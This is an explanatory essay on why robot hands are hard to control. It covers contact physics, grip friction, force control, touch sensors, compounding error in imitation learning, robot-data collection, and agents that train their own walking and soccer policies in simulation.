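A robot arm that holds its commanded position acts like a stiff spring. If that position lies a distance δ inside a solid surface, the hand presses on the surface with a force

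F = k · δ,

where k is the combined stiffness of the arm and the surface. Suppose k is 20 newtons per millimetre. A depth camera that misjudges the height of a table by 3 millimetres can then make the hand push on it with 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object.

The force also builds up quickly. If a hand with effective mass m meets a surface at speed v, and the contact has stiffness k, the force peaks at about v√(km) after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, a 2-kilogram hand moving at 10 centimetres a second reaches 20 newtons in 16 milliseconds. A policy that updates 30 times a second may still be using an image from before the collision, so a faster joint controller or some give in the motors and fingertips has to limit the force.

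Contact also changes which equations describe the motion. One set applies while a mug stands on a table, another when it moves with the hand that holds it, and a third when it slides between the fingers. Each fingertip can be off the object, stuck to it or sliding along it, so four fingertips allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, not counting contact with the table. A tiny difference in position can decide which combination occurs. In free motion, a millimetre's error in aim leaves the hand a millimetre off target, but a peg that comes down a millimetre off-centre may land on the rim of its hole and stay there.

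Whether a contact works can also depend on how the robot reached it. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot team's study, includes a scripted test in which a simulated humanoid pushes a box. Changing only the robot's approach or only the targets for its hands on the box failed, but changing both brought the box within 5 centimetres of its goal. This may help explain why, at the stages of the *Embodied First Exam* that require precision, giving GPT-6 Astra exact positions fixed almost none of its failures, while letting it retry fixed more.

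### How hard to squeeze

To lift an object between two fingers, a robot relies on friction. A fingertip that presses with a force N at right angles to the surface can resist a sideways force T only as long as

T ≤ μ · N,

where μ, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two materials and on whether they are wet. Beyond that limit the object slips.

A 200-gram cup weighs about 2 newtons, and each of the two fingers carries half. With μ = 0.5, each finger therefore has to press with at least 1 / 0.5 = 2 newtons. Lifting the cup with an acceleration a adds to the load, so the general condition is

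N ≥ m(g + a) / 2μ,

where m is the cup's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Surface of the cup | Force per finger, cup held still | Force per finger, cup speeding up at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 0.5) | 2.0 N | 3.0 N |
| Wet (μ = 0.2) | 4.9 N | 7.4 N |

The robot's grip must stay below the force that crushes the cup. If a thin plastic cup buckles at 6 newtons, the robot can hold it wet, but it can't jerk it upwards without dropping or crushing it. Moving slowly avoids the problem. The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that a slow-moving robot can rely on precise positioning where it would otherwise need to control force. The magazine gives this as part of the reason the humanoid Atlas moves much more slowly when it grasps car parts than when it touches only the floor.

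A robot that controls only the position of its fingers can still squeeze correctly if the object is soft. Suppose the cup yields by a millimetre for every 2 newtons. The safe range for the dry cup, from 2 to 6 newtons, then covers 2 millimetres of finger travel, which is a reasonable target for a gripper. If the cup were ten times as stiff, that travel would shrink to 0.2 millimetres. An egg is difficult to grip this way because it yields very little before it cracks.

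Cameras give only indirect clues to the quantities in the formula. A closed carton may be full or empty, and a wet handle can look much like a dry one. Boston Dynamics describes the same two limits, slipping and damage, when handling delicate objects, and has given Atlas touch-sensitive fingertips to help it avoid both.

### Commanding forces as well as positions

Roboticists have known how to make an arm press gently for more than 40 years. They program it to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

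F = K · (target − position) − D · velocity.

Here K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damping. Scott Kuindersma, a roboticist who recently left Boston Dynamics, gave Quanta Magazine the example of an arm writing on a whiteboard. The spring is soft in the direction pointing into the board and stiffer along the board's surface, so the marker presses lightly while it draws precise lines. If the soft direction has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, an error of 3 millimetres changes the force on the board by 1.5 newtons, compared with 60 newtons for the stiff arm.

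To choose the right settings, engineers need to know a lot about the robot, its surroundings and the task. Settings that work on a whiteboard are no use for turning a key. Better motors have made part of the job easier. Sangbae Kim of MIT pioneered a type in which the current is roughly proportional to the force, so the motor also works as a force sensor. These motors also give way on impact, which lets a robot survive mistakes that would break a conventional one.

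Most VLAs, however, learn to move between positions. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised "at how far you can push it, without any other sensing", but she thought even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough. Kuindersma says plenty of useful manipulation doesn't require force control, but he doesn't expect autonomous humanoids that control only position to be useful.

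### Letting go with some fingers

After picking up a screwdriver, a robot may have to turn it within its hand, which roboticists call in-hand manipulation. Each finger can push the tool only so far before it has to let go, move back and take a new hold while the others support the tool. If three fingers share an object's weight equally and one lets go, the other two have to press 50% harder, and their forces must still balance or they will push the object out of the hand.

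The Galbot team compared GPT-6 Astra with policies each trained on a single task of this kind. Both started from identical grasps in simulated hands. In two tasks, a hand with 22 joints had to keep an object, a cylinder in one task and a cuboid in the other, aligned with a target that turned steadily about a vertical axis. The cylinder's target turned at 57 degrees a second for 20 seconds, and the cuboid's at 11 degrees a second for 10 seconds. A step counted as on target if the object was within about 6 degrees of alignment. In two more tasks, a hand with 16 joints had to move a cylinder to a new position, once without turning it and once while turning it by 40 degrees.

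| Task and measure | GPT-6 Astra | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a cylinder: share of steps on target | 0.51% | 76.90% |
| Turn a cylinder: runs that lasted the full 20 seconds | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Turn a cuboid: share of steps on target | 4.40% | 63.50% |
| Turn a cuboid: runs that lasted the full 10 seconds | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Shift a cylinder: successes | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Shift and turn a cylinder: successes after the same number of steps | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

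GPT-6 Astra never dropped the cuboid, so a weak grip can't explain the result. If the target started aligned with the cuboid, a hand that only held on would have been on target for about half a second, or 5% of the run, which is at least as good as GPT-6 Astra's score. The cuboid turned, but much too slowly, and in the sequences the team examined, the fingers touched it in nearly the same places throughout. The model kept its grip by avoiding the releases the task required.

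The simulator gave GPT-6 Astra the object's exact position, orientation and speed, and information about the fingertips' contacts, and it paused while the model decided what to do. This also rules out poor vision, delay and a missing sense of touch as explanations. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of coordinating many contacts, which is closer to low-level control than to anything in the instruction.

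The comparison favoured the rotation policies, though. Each had practised for 524 million simulated steps, while GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations and no practice. Four of the five cuboid starts had also appeared in the policy's training. The policy chose a new movement at every step, whereas GPT-6 Astra could make only 100 decisions per run, each held for up to five steps. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can't work out finger movements as it goes. A coding agent that could train its own policy, as one did to win a soccer match in the *Embodied First Exam*, might do far better with the same hand.

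### What fingertips feel

Joint angles and the object's exact pose were enough for both trained rotation policies to run without touch readings. A real robot has to estimate that pose while its fingers hide much of the object, so touch has to supply some of the information the camera misses.

Touch also reveals what is carrying a load. A person passing a carton from one hand to the other would feel the weight shift to the receiving hand. When a simulated humanoid had to do this, the Galbot team found that GPT-6 Astra could mistake closed fingers for a secure grasp while the table or the other hand still bore the weight. The team's remedy was a visual check, in which the robot withdraws the assisting hand and watches whether the whole carton rises with the remaining hand.

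The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, according to research that the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure. One kind, the Meissner corpuscle, detects the faint vibrations of an object that has started to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping the object. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension.

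Individual robot sensors compare surprisingly well with human touch. The most detailed ones have a small camera behind a soft fingertip and calculate shape and force from how the surface deforms. BLOG@CACM lists figures for both.

| Measure | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial detail at the fingertip | Two points 2.8–3.5 mm apart | Contact shape to 0.03–0.1 mm |
| Sensitivity to force | A change of about 0.16 N at 1 N | Median error of about 0.026 N, in good conditions |
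| Pinch between two fingertips | About 69 N | A few dozen newtons per fingertip |
| Size of parts handled | 7 mm pegs, placed and removed in seconds | Often a centimetre or more in controlled tests |

The first row overstates robots' sense of touch, because telling two points apart is a cruder test than sensing a shape. The laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist whom Brooks cites, found that human touch receptors respond to detail on the scale of a single fingerprint ridge. Robots are further behind humans when it comes to the whole hand. Nobody has yet covered a robot hand in skin that is both sensitive and durable, and robots can't use the level of detail their best fingertips provide across an entire hand.

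### Brooks's case against learning from video

By September 2025, Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train humanoids on video of people doing everyday jobs. Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argued in an essay published that month that robots would not become dexterous this way, because the recordings leave out what the hands feel.

Part of his evidence is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in 7 seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed and she takes about four times as long. She fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another one round in her fingers. The videos are good evidence that touch makes handling small objects faster and surer, but they show only one person doing one task, and she could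 still feel with the rest of her hand. She also completed the task with numbed fingertips, mainly by sight and with help from a lifetime of handling things.

Brooks's main argument is that nobody knows how to prepare touch data for machine learning. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language using input that engineers had prepared, although people often credit systems that learned everything from raw recordings. For speech, engineers split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. For images, they arranged pixels in a grid and used networks modelled on the visual cortex. For language, they cut text into common fragments of words. These methods built on older technologies for storing sound, pictures and language so that people elsewhere could make sense of them. No such technology exists for touch, so nobody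 knows which parts of the signal a robot needs.

Brooks adds that companies may be teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy reacts to the current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan for the whole manipulation and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that human-level dexterity within decades is "pure fantasy thinking", and that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who expect humanoids to take over such work.

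Brooks's argument is strongest as an account of what video lacks, and his opponents largely accept that part. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are missing from video and human demonstrations. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because three earlier successes don't prove that touch needs a comparable history of engineering, and many newer image models have less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes.

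Robots have also got further without touch than Brooks's argument might suggest. He cites a list of 15 household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, to show how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence's 52% average was on tasks from this list, using simple grippers. The robots were trained separately for each task, so the results don't show the general dexterity Brooks has in mind.

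Another reply is that robots can learn about force without recordings of it. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Quanta Magazine that the approach is to choose motors that regulate force well, let a neural network practise a million times in simulation, and then transfer it to the robot. The rotation policies in the Galbot tests were trained this way, though nobody ran them on a physical hand. Such practice carries over to a real robot only if the simulator gets friction and contact right.

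Researchers are also beginning to record touch. Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks praises this as a step towards the right data but considers it far short of human touch.

### Touch as text

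Zhou and colleagues tested how much a sense of touch helps a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, control a simulated arm on five tasks that depend heavily on contact, such as inserting an HDMI plug and putting a bottle on a shelf. They changed only the information the model received, to test whether other information can replace touch.

| Information given to GPT-6 Astra | Success in 100 trials |
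|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch readings without camera images | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as numbers | 50% |
| Camera images, touch pictures and written forces | 48% |

Giving the model force readings as text more than tripled the success rate. With the HDMI plug, the model could interpret a rise in vertical force as a sign that something was blocking the plug, correct its position, and resume once the force dropped. A camera image might look almost the same before and after the plug caught.

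The pictures from the touch sensors helped much less than the numbers. The pictures show pressure across the pad and look nothing like ordinary photographs, so GPT-6 Astra was probably trained on few images like them. Like the touch numbers, a compass reading helped the walking robots in Anthropic's study by giving the model a quantity it could reason about directly. Some of the apparent lack of touch data may therefore be a problem with its format, which is easy to fix for a model that reads text well.

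Even with the best information, half of the trials failed. The tasks came from UniVTAC, a benchmark designed around touch, so the 36-point gain is weak evidence about tasks like clearing a table. UniVTAC can generate matching camera and touch data in large quantities. This data could partly fill the gap in recordings that worries Brooks, as long as the simulated sensors behave like real ones.

### The hand or its controller

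Tedrake's remark that today's hardware is very capable with a human brain in charge suggests a test of whether hands or their controllers limit robots more. If a person can do a job by teleoperating a robot, the hardware is capable of it, and a robot that fails at the same job with the same cameras and motors needs a better controller. The same reasoning applies when any other controller succeeds. Tedrake offered no measurements, but the Galbot tests provide some.

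In two experiments with simulated hands, the controller was clearly a limit. The trained policy turned the cylinder with the same hand that GPT-6 Astra used, so the joints and motors evidently permitted the rotation. In the other experiment, the Galbot team fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. The hands can do all ten if the demonstrations show completed tasks, as they normally do. But the policy averaged 44.2 points out of 100, with partial credit, and scored only 6 for standing an egg upright and 10 for putting bread into slots.

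An operator's success shows that the robot's hardware can do a task, but a failure may be due to the interface. Holson lists the usual faults, which Brooks reprints: operators get no force feedback at the wrists and no sense of touch, and they can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. From videos, Holson guesses that robots trained on such demonstrations achieve a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but an operator who can't fasten a button through such a system hasn't shown that the robot's fingers are incapable of it.

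An operator's success also doesn't mean that a policy can learn the job without touch. The operator can see a towel stretch and judge roughly how hard the robot is pulling, because they have pulled on many towels. The recording contains the images and movements but not that experience. Operators can also work slowly, which a simple success rate doesn't measure.

Durability is missing from the argument. A factory needs a hand that survives constant use, which a demonstration of a few minutes can't show. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and working life that industry requires. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off", and that many current designs give up reliability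 and ease of manufacture. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, reprints an excerpt in which the magazine judges that hands which fit everything into a human shape are fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations.

The hands on Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot show how one company has handled the trade-off. The original gripper was prone to failure with extended use, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*. The company replaced it with a sturdier one that had three fingers, seven motors, touch sensors in the fingertips and a camera in the palm. In October 2026 it presented a smaller hand with four fingers, designed for mass production. Губайловский's *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* reports that the company left out the little finger to keep the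 hand simple and reliable.

The engineers first tried living with four fingers themselves, according to Фокин (2026) in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*. This test applies Tedrake's reasoning to hand design. If people can do a job without the little finger, a robot hand probably doesn't need one for it. 김 (2026) reports in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* that the finished hand is about the size of a person's and can drill a hole in wood and tighten a nut with its fingertips. Those demonstrations show that the mechanism can do such work, but not how often it succeeds or how many nuts it can tighten before a finger wears out. The new hand has 13 independent movements, compared with seven in the three-fingered gripper, so its controller has nearly twice as many to coordinate.

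## Learning to move from demonstrations and simulation

Most companies now train a policy to control a robot hand instead of programming every finger movement. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of what robots can do, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a large pretrained model. What such a model can do depends heavily on its training data and where that data came from.

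### How a VLA learns a movement

Most of the training data for a VLA has come from teleoperation, in which an operator repeatedly steers the robot through a task such as folding a towel. Holson, who drew up the list of household challenges, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that operators usually repeat a task hundreds of times. Each repetition yields a few minutes of video from several cameras and a precise record of every motor's position.

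Software cuts the recordings into examples. Each example pairs an input (the camera images, joint readings and instruction at one moment) with what the operator did next, perhaps over the following second. Training adjusts the network until the movements it predicts from the input are close to the operator's. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a 4-billion-parameter open Google language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The language model provides knowledge of words and objects from its earlier training, and the action expert generates the motion.

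Many recent policies generate motion by starting with random numbers and refining them in several passes until they resemble an operator's movements. The random start is useful because operators do the same job in different ways. If half of them pick up a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a network that predicts the average will close the fingers somewhere in between. Different random starts can lead to either grasp, and both would work.

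Companies usually train a model on many tasks first and then fine-tune it on the one they want. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of demonstrations per task for most of the jobs on which its robots averaged 52%. Rivière and Denain also describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a fine-tuned general model matched or beat single-task policies in nearly every case.

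Holson had expected some of his challenges, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone. He concluded that "you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works". For those tasks, at least, robots seem to have lacked practice rather than force sensing.

### A small slip and its consequences

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. A skilled operator rarely lets the hand drift 3 centimetres to the left of a cup, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When a policy lets the hand drift a little, the camera image differs slightly from the training data, and the next movement is likely to be slightly worse. That movement takes the robot further from the training data, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

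Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation the expert's demonstrations cover. A task has T steps, and each step costs at most 1. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make εT of them on average. Ross and Bagnell showed that the extra cost can instead be as high as

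ε · T².

A robot imitating a task of T steps has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect up to T steps, so the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that this does happen in some problems.

At 20 steps a second, a 500-step task lasts 25 seconds. The table is for a policy that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps. The third column shows the results if the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so that every later step is also wrong.

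| Length of task | Wrong steps if slips have no after-effects (εT) | Wrong steps if the policy never recovers | Upper limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 steps | 0.5 | 107 | 250 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

For the 500-step task, the limit is 500 times the cost without after-effects. Lengthening the task from 100 steps to 500 raises the limit 25-fold.

Real policies often do better, because many mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues show that if an expert could recover from any single mistake in at most u extra steps, the policy's mistakes add at most uεT steps in total. With u = 5, that is 2.5 steps in the 500-step task. But here ε must be the error rate in the situations the policy's own actions lead to, and ordinary demonstrations don't train it for those.

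Their remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples. The policy runs and drifts off course, an expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Using it on a robot requires paying people to watch and correct the machine while it is still making mistakes.

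### Why movement is harder to copy than text

A language model also learns largely by imitation and builds on its own earlier output, but it chooses each token from a fixed list, so it can choose exactly the right one. A robot policy will always be slightly off because a joint angle can take any value in a range.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error in imitation can grow exponentially with the task's length when movements are continuous, whereas with discrete choices it grows at most as a power of that length. For example, if every step enlarges a deviation by 2%, 500 steps multiply it by about 20,000, turning a hundredth of a millimetre into 20 centimetres.

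Surprisingly, this can happen even when the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady its own system but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner wouldn't be imitating the expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the demonstrations well will therefore amplify small errors in at least one of the systems. In a simulation based on this idea, a controller that did nothing and one that moved at random both ended up closer to the expert's path than any of the trained policies.

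The theorem covers policies that choose one movement at a time as a smooth function of the current state, plus at most a fixed amount of random noise. Diffusion policies, described above, did better in the simulation, and sending movements in chunks of eight rather than one at a time helped further. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), explains that chunking limits how often the policy reacts to its own errors, which keeps them from compounding. Reacting less often reduces the robot's overcorrections, but it also makes the robot slow to notice a moved cup.

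Better data is another solution. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even simple behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of situations. The follow-up gets that spread by adding random noise to the expert's movements during recording, which the expert then has to correct. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require anyone to label the policy's mistakes afterwards.

These results give a mathematical reason to expect copying to work less well for movement than for text. They are worst-case results about systems that the researchers built to be difficult, and they don't predict how often a given robot will fail. The same mathematics suggests remedies, and most current policies already use at least one.

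### The 100,000-year estimate

Covering more situations takes more data, and robotics had very little at first. Text was already on the internet, but almost nobody had recorded what a robot's motors should do.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data he knew of held about one year of experience, which many robots working together had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

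The estimate depends on several assumptions. It measures data by the time a person would take to get through it, although an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels may teach a network very different amounts. It assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text, even though a VLA starts from a model already trained on that text. It also counts only recordings that pair video with motor commands, and assumes that data collection will not speed up.

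The last assumption failed quickly. The table converts recent figures into years of round-the-clock recording.

| Collection | Amount | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of a vision-language model (Goldberg) | 100,000 years | Text and images |
| YouTube (Goldberg) | 35,000 years | Video without motor commands |
| Largest teleoperated set, 2025 (Goldberg) | 1 year | Robot video and motor positions |
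| Ambi Robotics' package sorters, over four years (Goldberg) | 22 years | Working robots |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 31 years | Real-world handling of objects |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 57 years | People wearing recording devices |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 114 years | First-person video of people |

Generalist, a company that trains robot models, nearly doubled its collection of training data in five months. If the collection kept nearly doubling every five months, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about five years. Such growth seldom lasts, and the largest collections were built by recording people rather than robots. Still, changing one assumption cuts the forecast from 100,000 years to five, so it is of little use for predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive.

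Goldberg wants companies to start now by combining trained models with conventional engineering, such as geometry-based motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to sell. Those robots would then collect data for the next model as they work. Ambi's machines already do this while sorting packages, and human operators help when a package gets dropped, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he is also describing his own company's strategy.

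### Experience without a robot

Generalist announced its first large data collection in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". It supported this claim with a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and the model's error in predicting the next movement. Prediction error is a useful measure, but a policy that predicts recorded movements well can still fail when it controls a robot, because errors in its own movements compound.

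The company's next model, GEN-1, came with better evidence. Generalist pretrained it without robot data, using only recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they worked. It then fine-tuned the model with about an hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
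| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Comparing GEN-0 with the version that had no pretraining gives the clearest evidence for the value of the recordings, since both use the same design. GEN-1 also had more computing power, practice by trial and error and new methods for running the model, so its gain can't be credited to data alone. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, which shows that compounding error can be controlled on a simple, repetitive job. The company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

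In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could pick up a task from one example. An operator places a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempts the task with no further training. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised that to 83%. The updates changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model mostly had the skills already.

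The tasks were short, and the results come from the company that sells the model. But if further testing confirms them, learning a new skill now takes minutes of demonstrations instead of hours, as long as the skill resembles something in the pretraining data.

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on reusing skills across robots. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model could fold laundry on a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding recordings. The data did include laundry folding on other robots, so the model had to adapt a known skill to a different robot. The company calls this a first sign that models can recombine what they have learned. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) launched a more modest commercial service in October, which lets customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model on it.

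Ordinary video would be an even cheaper source of training data. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video recorded by people. In a smaller test by NVIDIA, a policy's success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 15% to 55% after further training that included videos of people handling those objects.

Goldberg doubts that video can supply precise movements, because software has to reconstruct the position of each finger in three dimensions from a flat image. Some of Generalist's recordings avoid this problem because people make them using a pair of handheld grippers that log their own movements. This does not resolve Brooks's objection that video leaves out what the hands feel.

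Other roboticists think more data of any kind won't be enough. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that "the VLA architecture is just all wrong". He wants to rebuild the models so they learn about forces and accelerations from the start. Tedrake favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models. The results from 2026 fit Tedrake's view better so far, though mostly on tasks where rough control of force is good enough.

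### How robots learned to walk

Walking is a good test of whether movement is hard for machines in general. It is one of the oldest animal skills, so on Moravec's account it should be among the hardest to reproduce. In 2015 the world's best humanoid robots kept falling over at a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, but today the humanoid robot Atlas can breakdance.

Engineers used to program each movement of a walking robot from equations for a simplified body, for example by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Now they use reinforcement learning, in which a control policy improves by trial and error. A simulated robot tries to walk and receives a score, which might reward forward progress and penalise falling. Training makes the movements that led to higher scores more likely, and the robot tries again, often in thousands of copies at once.

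Training in simulation avoids compounding error because the policy can practise many times in the situations its own mistakes create.

The motors mattered too. Kim told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning earlier, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever reality differed from the simulation. Kim's force-regulating motors survived and made a real leg behave much like the simulated one.

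Small errors also matter little when a robot is standing. A 35-kilogram humanoid presses on the floor with an average force of about 340 newtons, however hard or soft the simulated floor is, because the force has to support the robot's weight. A foot that lands a centimetre off target is usually still on the floor. Engineers can handle many of the remaining differences between simulation and reality by varying friction, weight and delays during training, so that the real robot resembles another of the simulated variations.

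Walking is still not a solved problem for humanoids. Quanta Magazine asked Hurst and Kuindersma whether their companies' humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst said "Not reliably", and Kuindersma said "I don't think it's totally solved". Part of the difficulty lies outside walking, though, because a robot also needs its hands to open a door and perception to climb an unfamiliar staircase.

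Even with those limits, walking is evidence against any general law that movement is harder for machines than thought. Walking was hard for decades, then became much easier within a few years, once robots could practice extensively in realistic simulations. This doesn't show that using hands will become easier in the same way.

### Why simulated hands are less useful

Goldberg accepts that simulation works for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. When fingers hold something, edges and surfaces touch and separate, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. Engineers can hardly measure these things, let alone model them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

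The cup from the earlier examples shows why. No fixed quantity like the robot's weight determines how hard two fingers squeeze. If the contact has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and the simulator makes the cup 0.1 millimetres too wide on each side, each simulated finger presses with an extra 2 newtons, which is all the force needed to hold the dry cup. A policy that learned to rely on this extra force would drop the real cup.

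Varying the physics during training helps less here than it does with walking. A policy without touch sensing would have to squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons every time to hold both dry and wet cups safely, and the thin plastic cup buckles at 6 newtons. Wider variation narrows the margin between those two forces.

Simulation can still contribute. In one of its GEN-1.5 experiments, Generalist recorded a demonstration entirely in a simulator, put it in the model's memory, and had a real robot perform the task. The model's pretraining contained no simulated data. The demonstration therefore only had to show what to do, and what the model had learned from real objects supplied the details of contact. This worked for some tasks, but Generalist gives no success rate.

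### Agents that train their own policies

A person usually sets up this kind of training, chooses the score and fixes what goes wrong. The soccer task in the *Embodied First Exam* tested whether a coding agent could do that job in four hours. The agent had to control its team of two humanoids joint by joint, against two opponents that used a trained policy.

Wang and colleagues offered the match in two versions. One came with a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library, copies of the match to train in, and instructions with an example of training a robot to walk. The other had only ordinary processors and no machine-learning software. The table combines the Standard and Realtime settings.

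| Outcome | With graphics processor and library | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
| Played the match with that policy | 14 | 0 |
| Scored a goal | 9 | 3 |
| Won | 4 | 0 |

All four wins came from agents that played with a policy they had trained. The clearest comparison is between GPT-6 Astra with and without the graphics processor. With it, the model trained policies for walking and controlling the ball, added tactics in ordinary code, and won 10–8. Its robots walked 690 metres, almost exactly as far as the opponent's. Without the graphics processor, the model wrote a walking program by hand and tuned it with automated search. Its robots fell 59 times, and the match ended early at 3–13.

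The two versions differed in hardware, software, practice copies and instructions, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The result also covers only one task with one starting scene, and several attempts used the same models. The example in the instructions may have been important, because agents rarely chose to train a policy elsewhere. A coding agent read the logs of 1,489 attempts sampled from across the exam and labelled six as training a policy, although few of the other tests offered both the hardware and a suitable library. The five agents that won the soccer match with full access to the simulator all reused the walking network that came with the opponent.

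Even so, the result blurs the distinction between reasoning and movement. GPT-6 Astra could not make a humanoid cross the Galbot team's obstacle course by choosing the joint movements itself, but it could build a controller that walks. It did the engineering work of setting up the training, judging the results and combining the policies, while the physical skill came from millions of simulated attempts. If this approach works widely, an agent's motor skills will depend partly on its programming ability and computing power, both of which are improving quickly.

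The soccer agents also had an advantage over real robots because they trained in copies of the match they would play. Another part of the exam, RoboEngineer, has agents tune a controller in one simulator and then use it in a second whose physics differ in undisclosed ways. This is closer to transferring a controller from simulation to a real robot, although the second environment is also simulated.

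An agent could probably get a robot to walk the way human engineers already have, by training a policy in simulation and transferring it to hardware. For hands, it would need either a better simulator or practice on the robot itself, which is slow. The policies that turned a cylinder in the Galbot tests had trained for 524 million steps. At 100 steps a second, a single physical hand would need 61 days of continuous movement to match that, assuming its fingers didn't wear out first.

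Starting from a pretrained policy could cut this time a lot. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that makes a VLA faster at precise tasks through trial and error, using a few hours of data. A coding agent might run such sessions by itself, but it would need a way to tell whether each attempt had worked and to put the objects back for the next one.

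## A general-purpose model as the robot's controller

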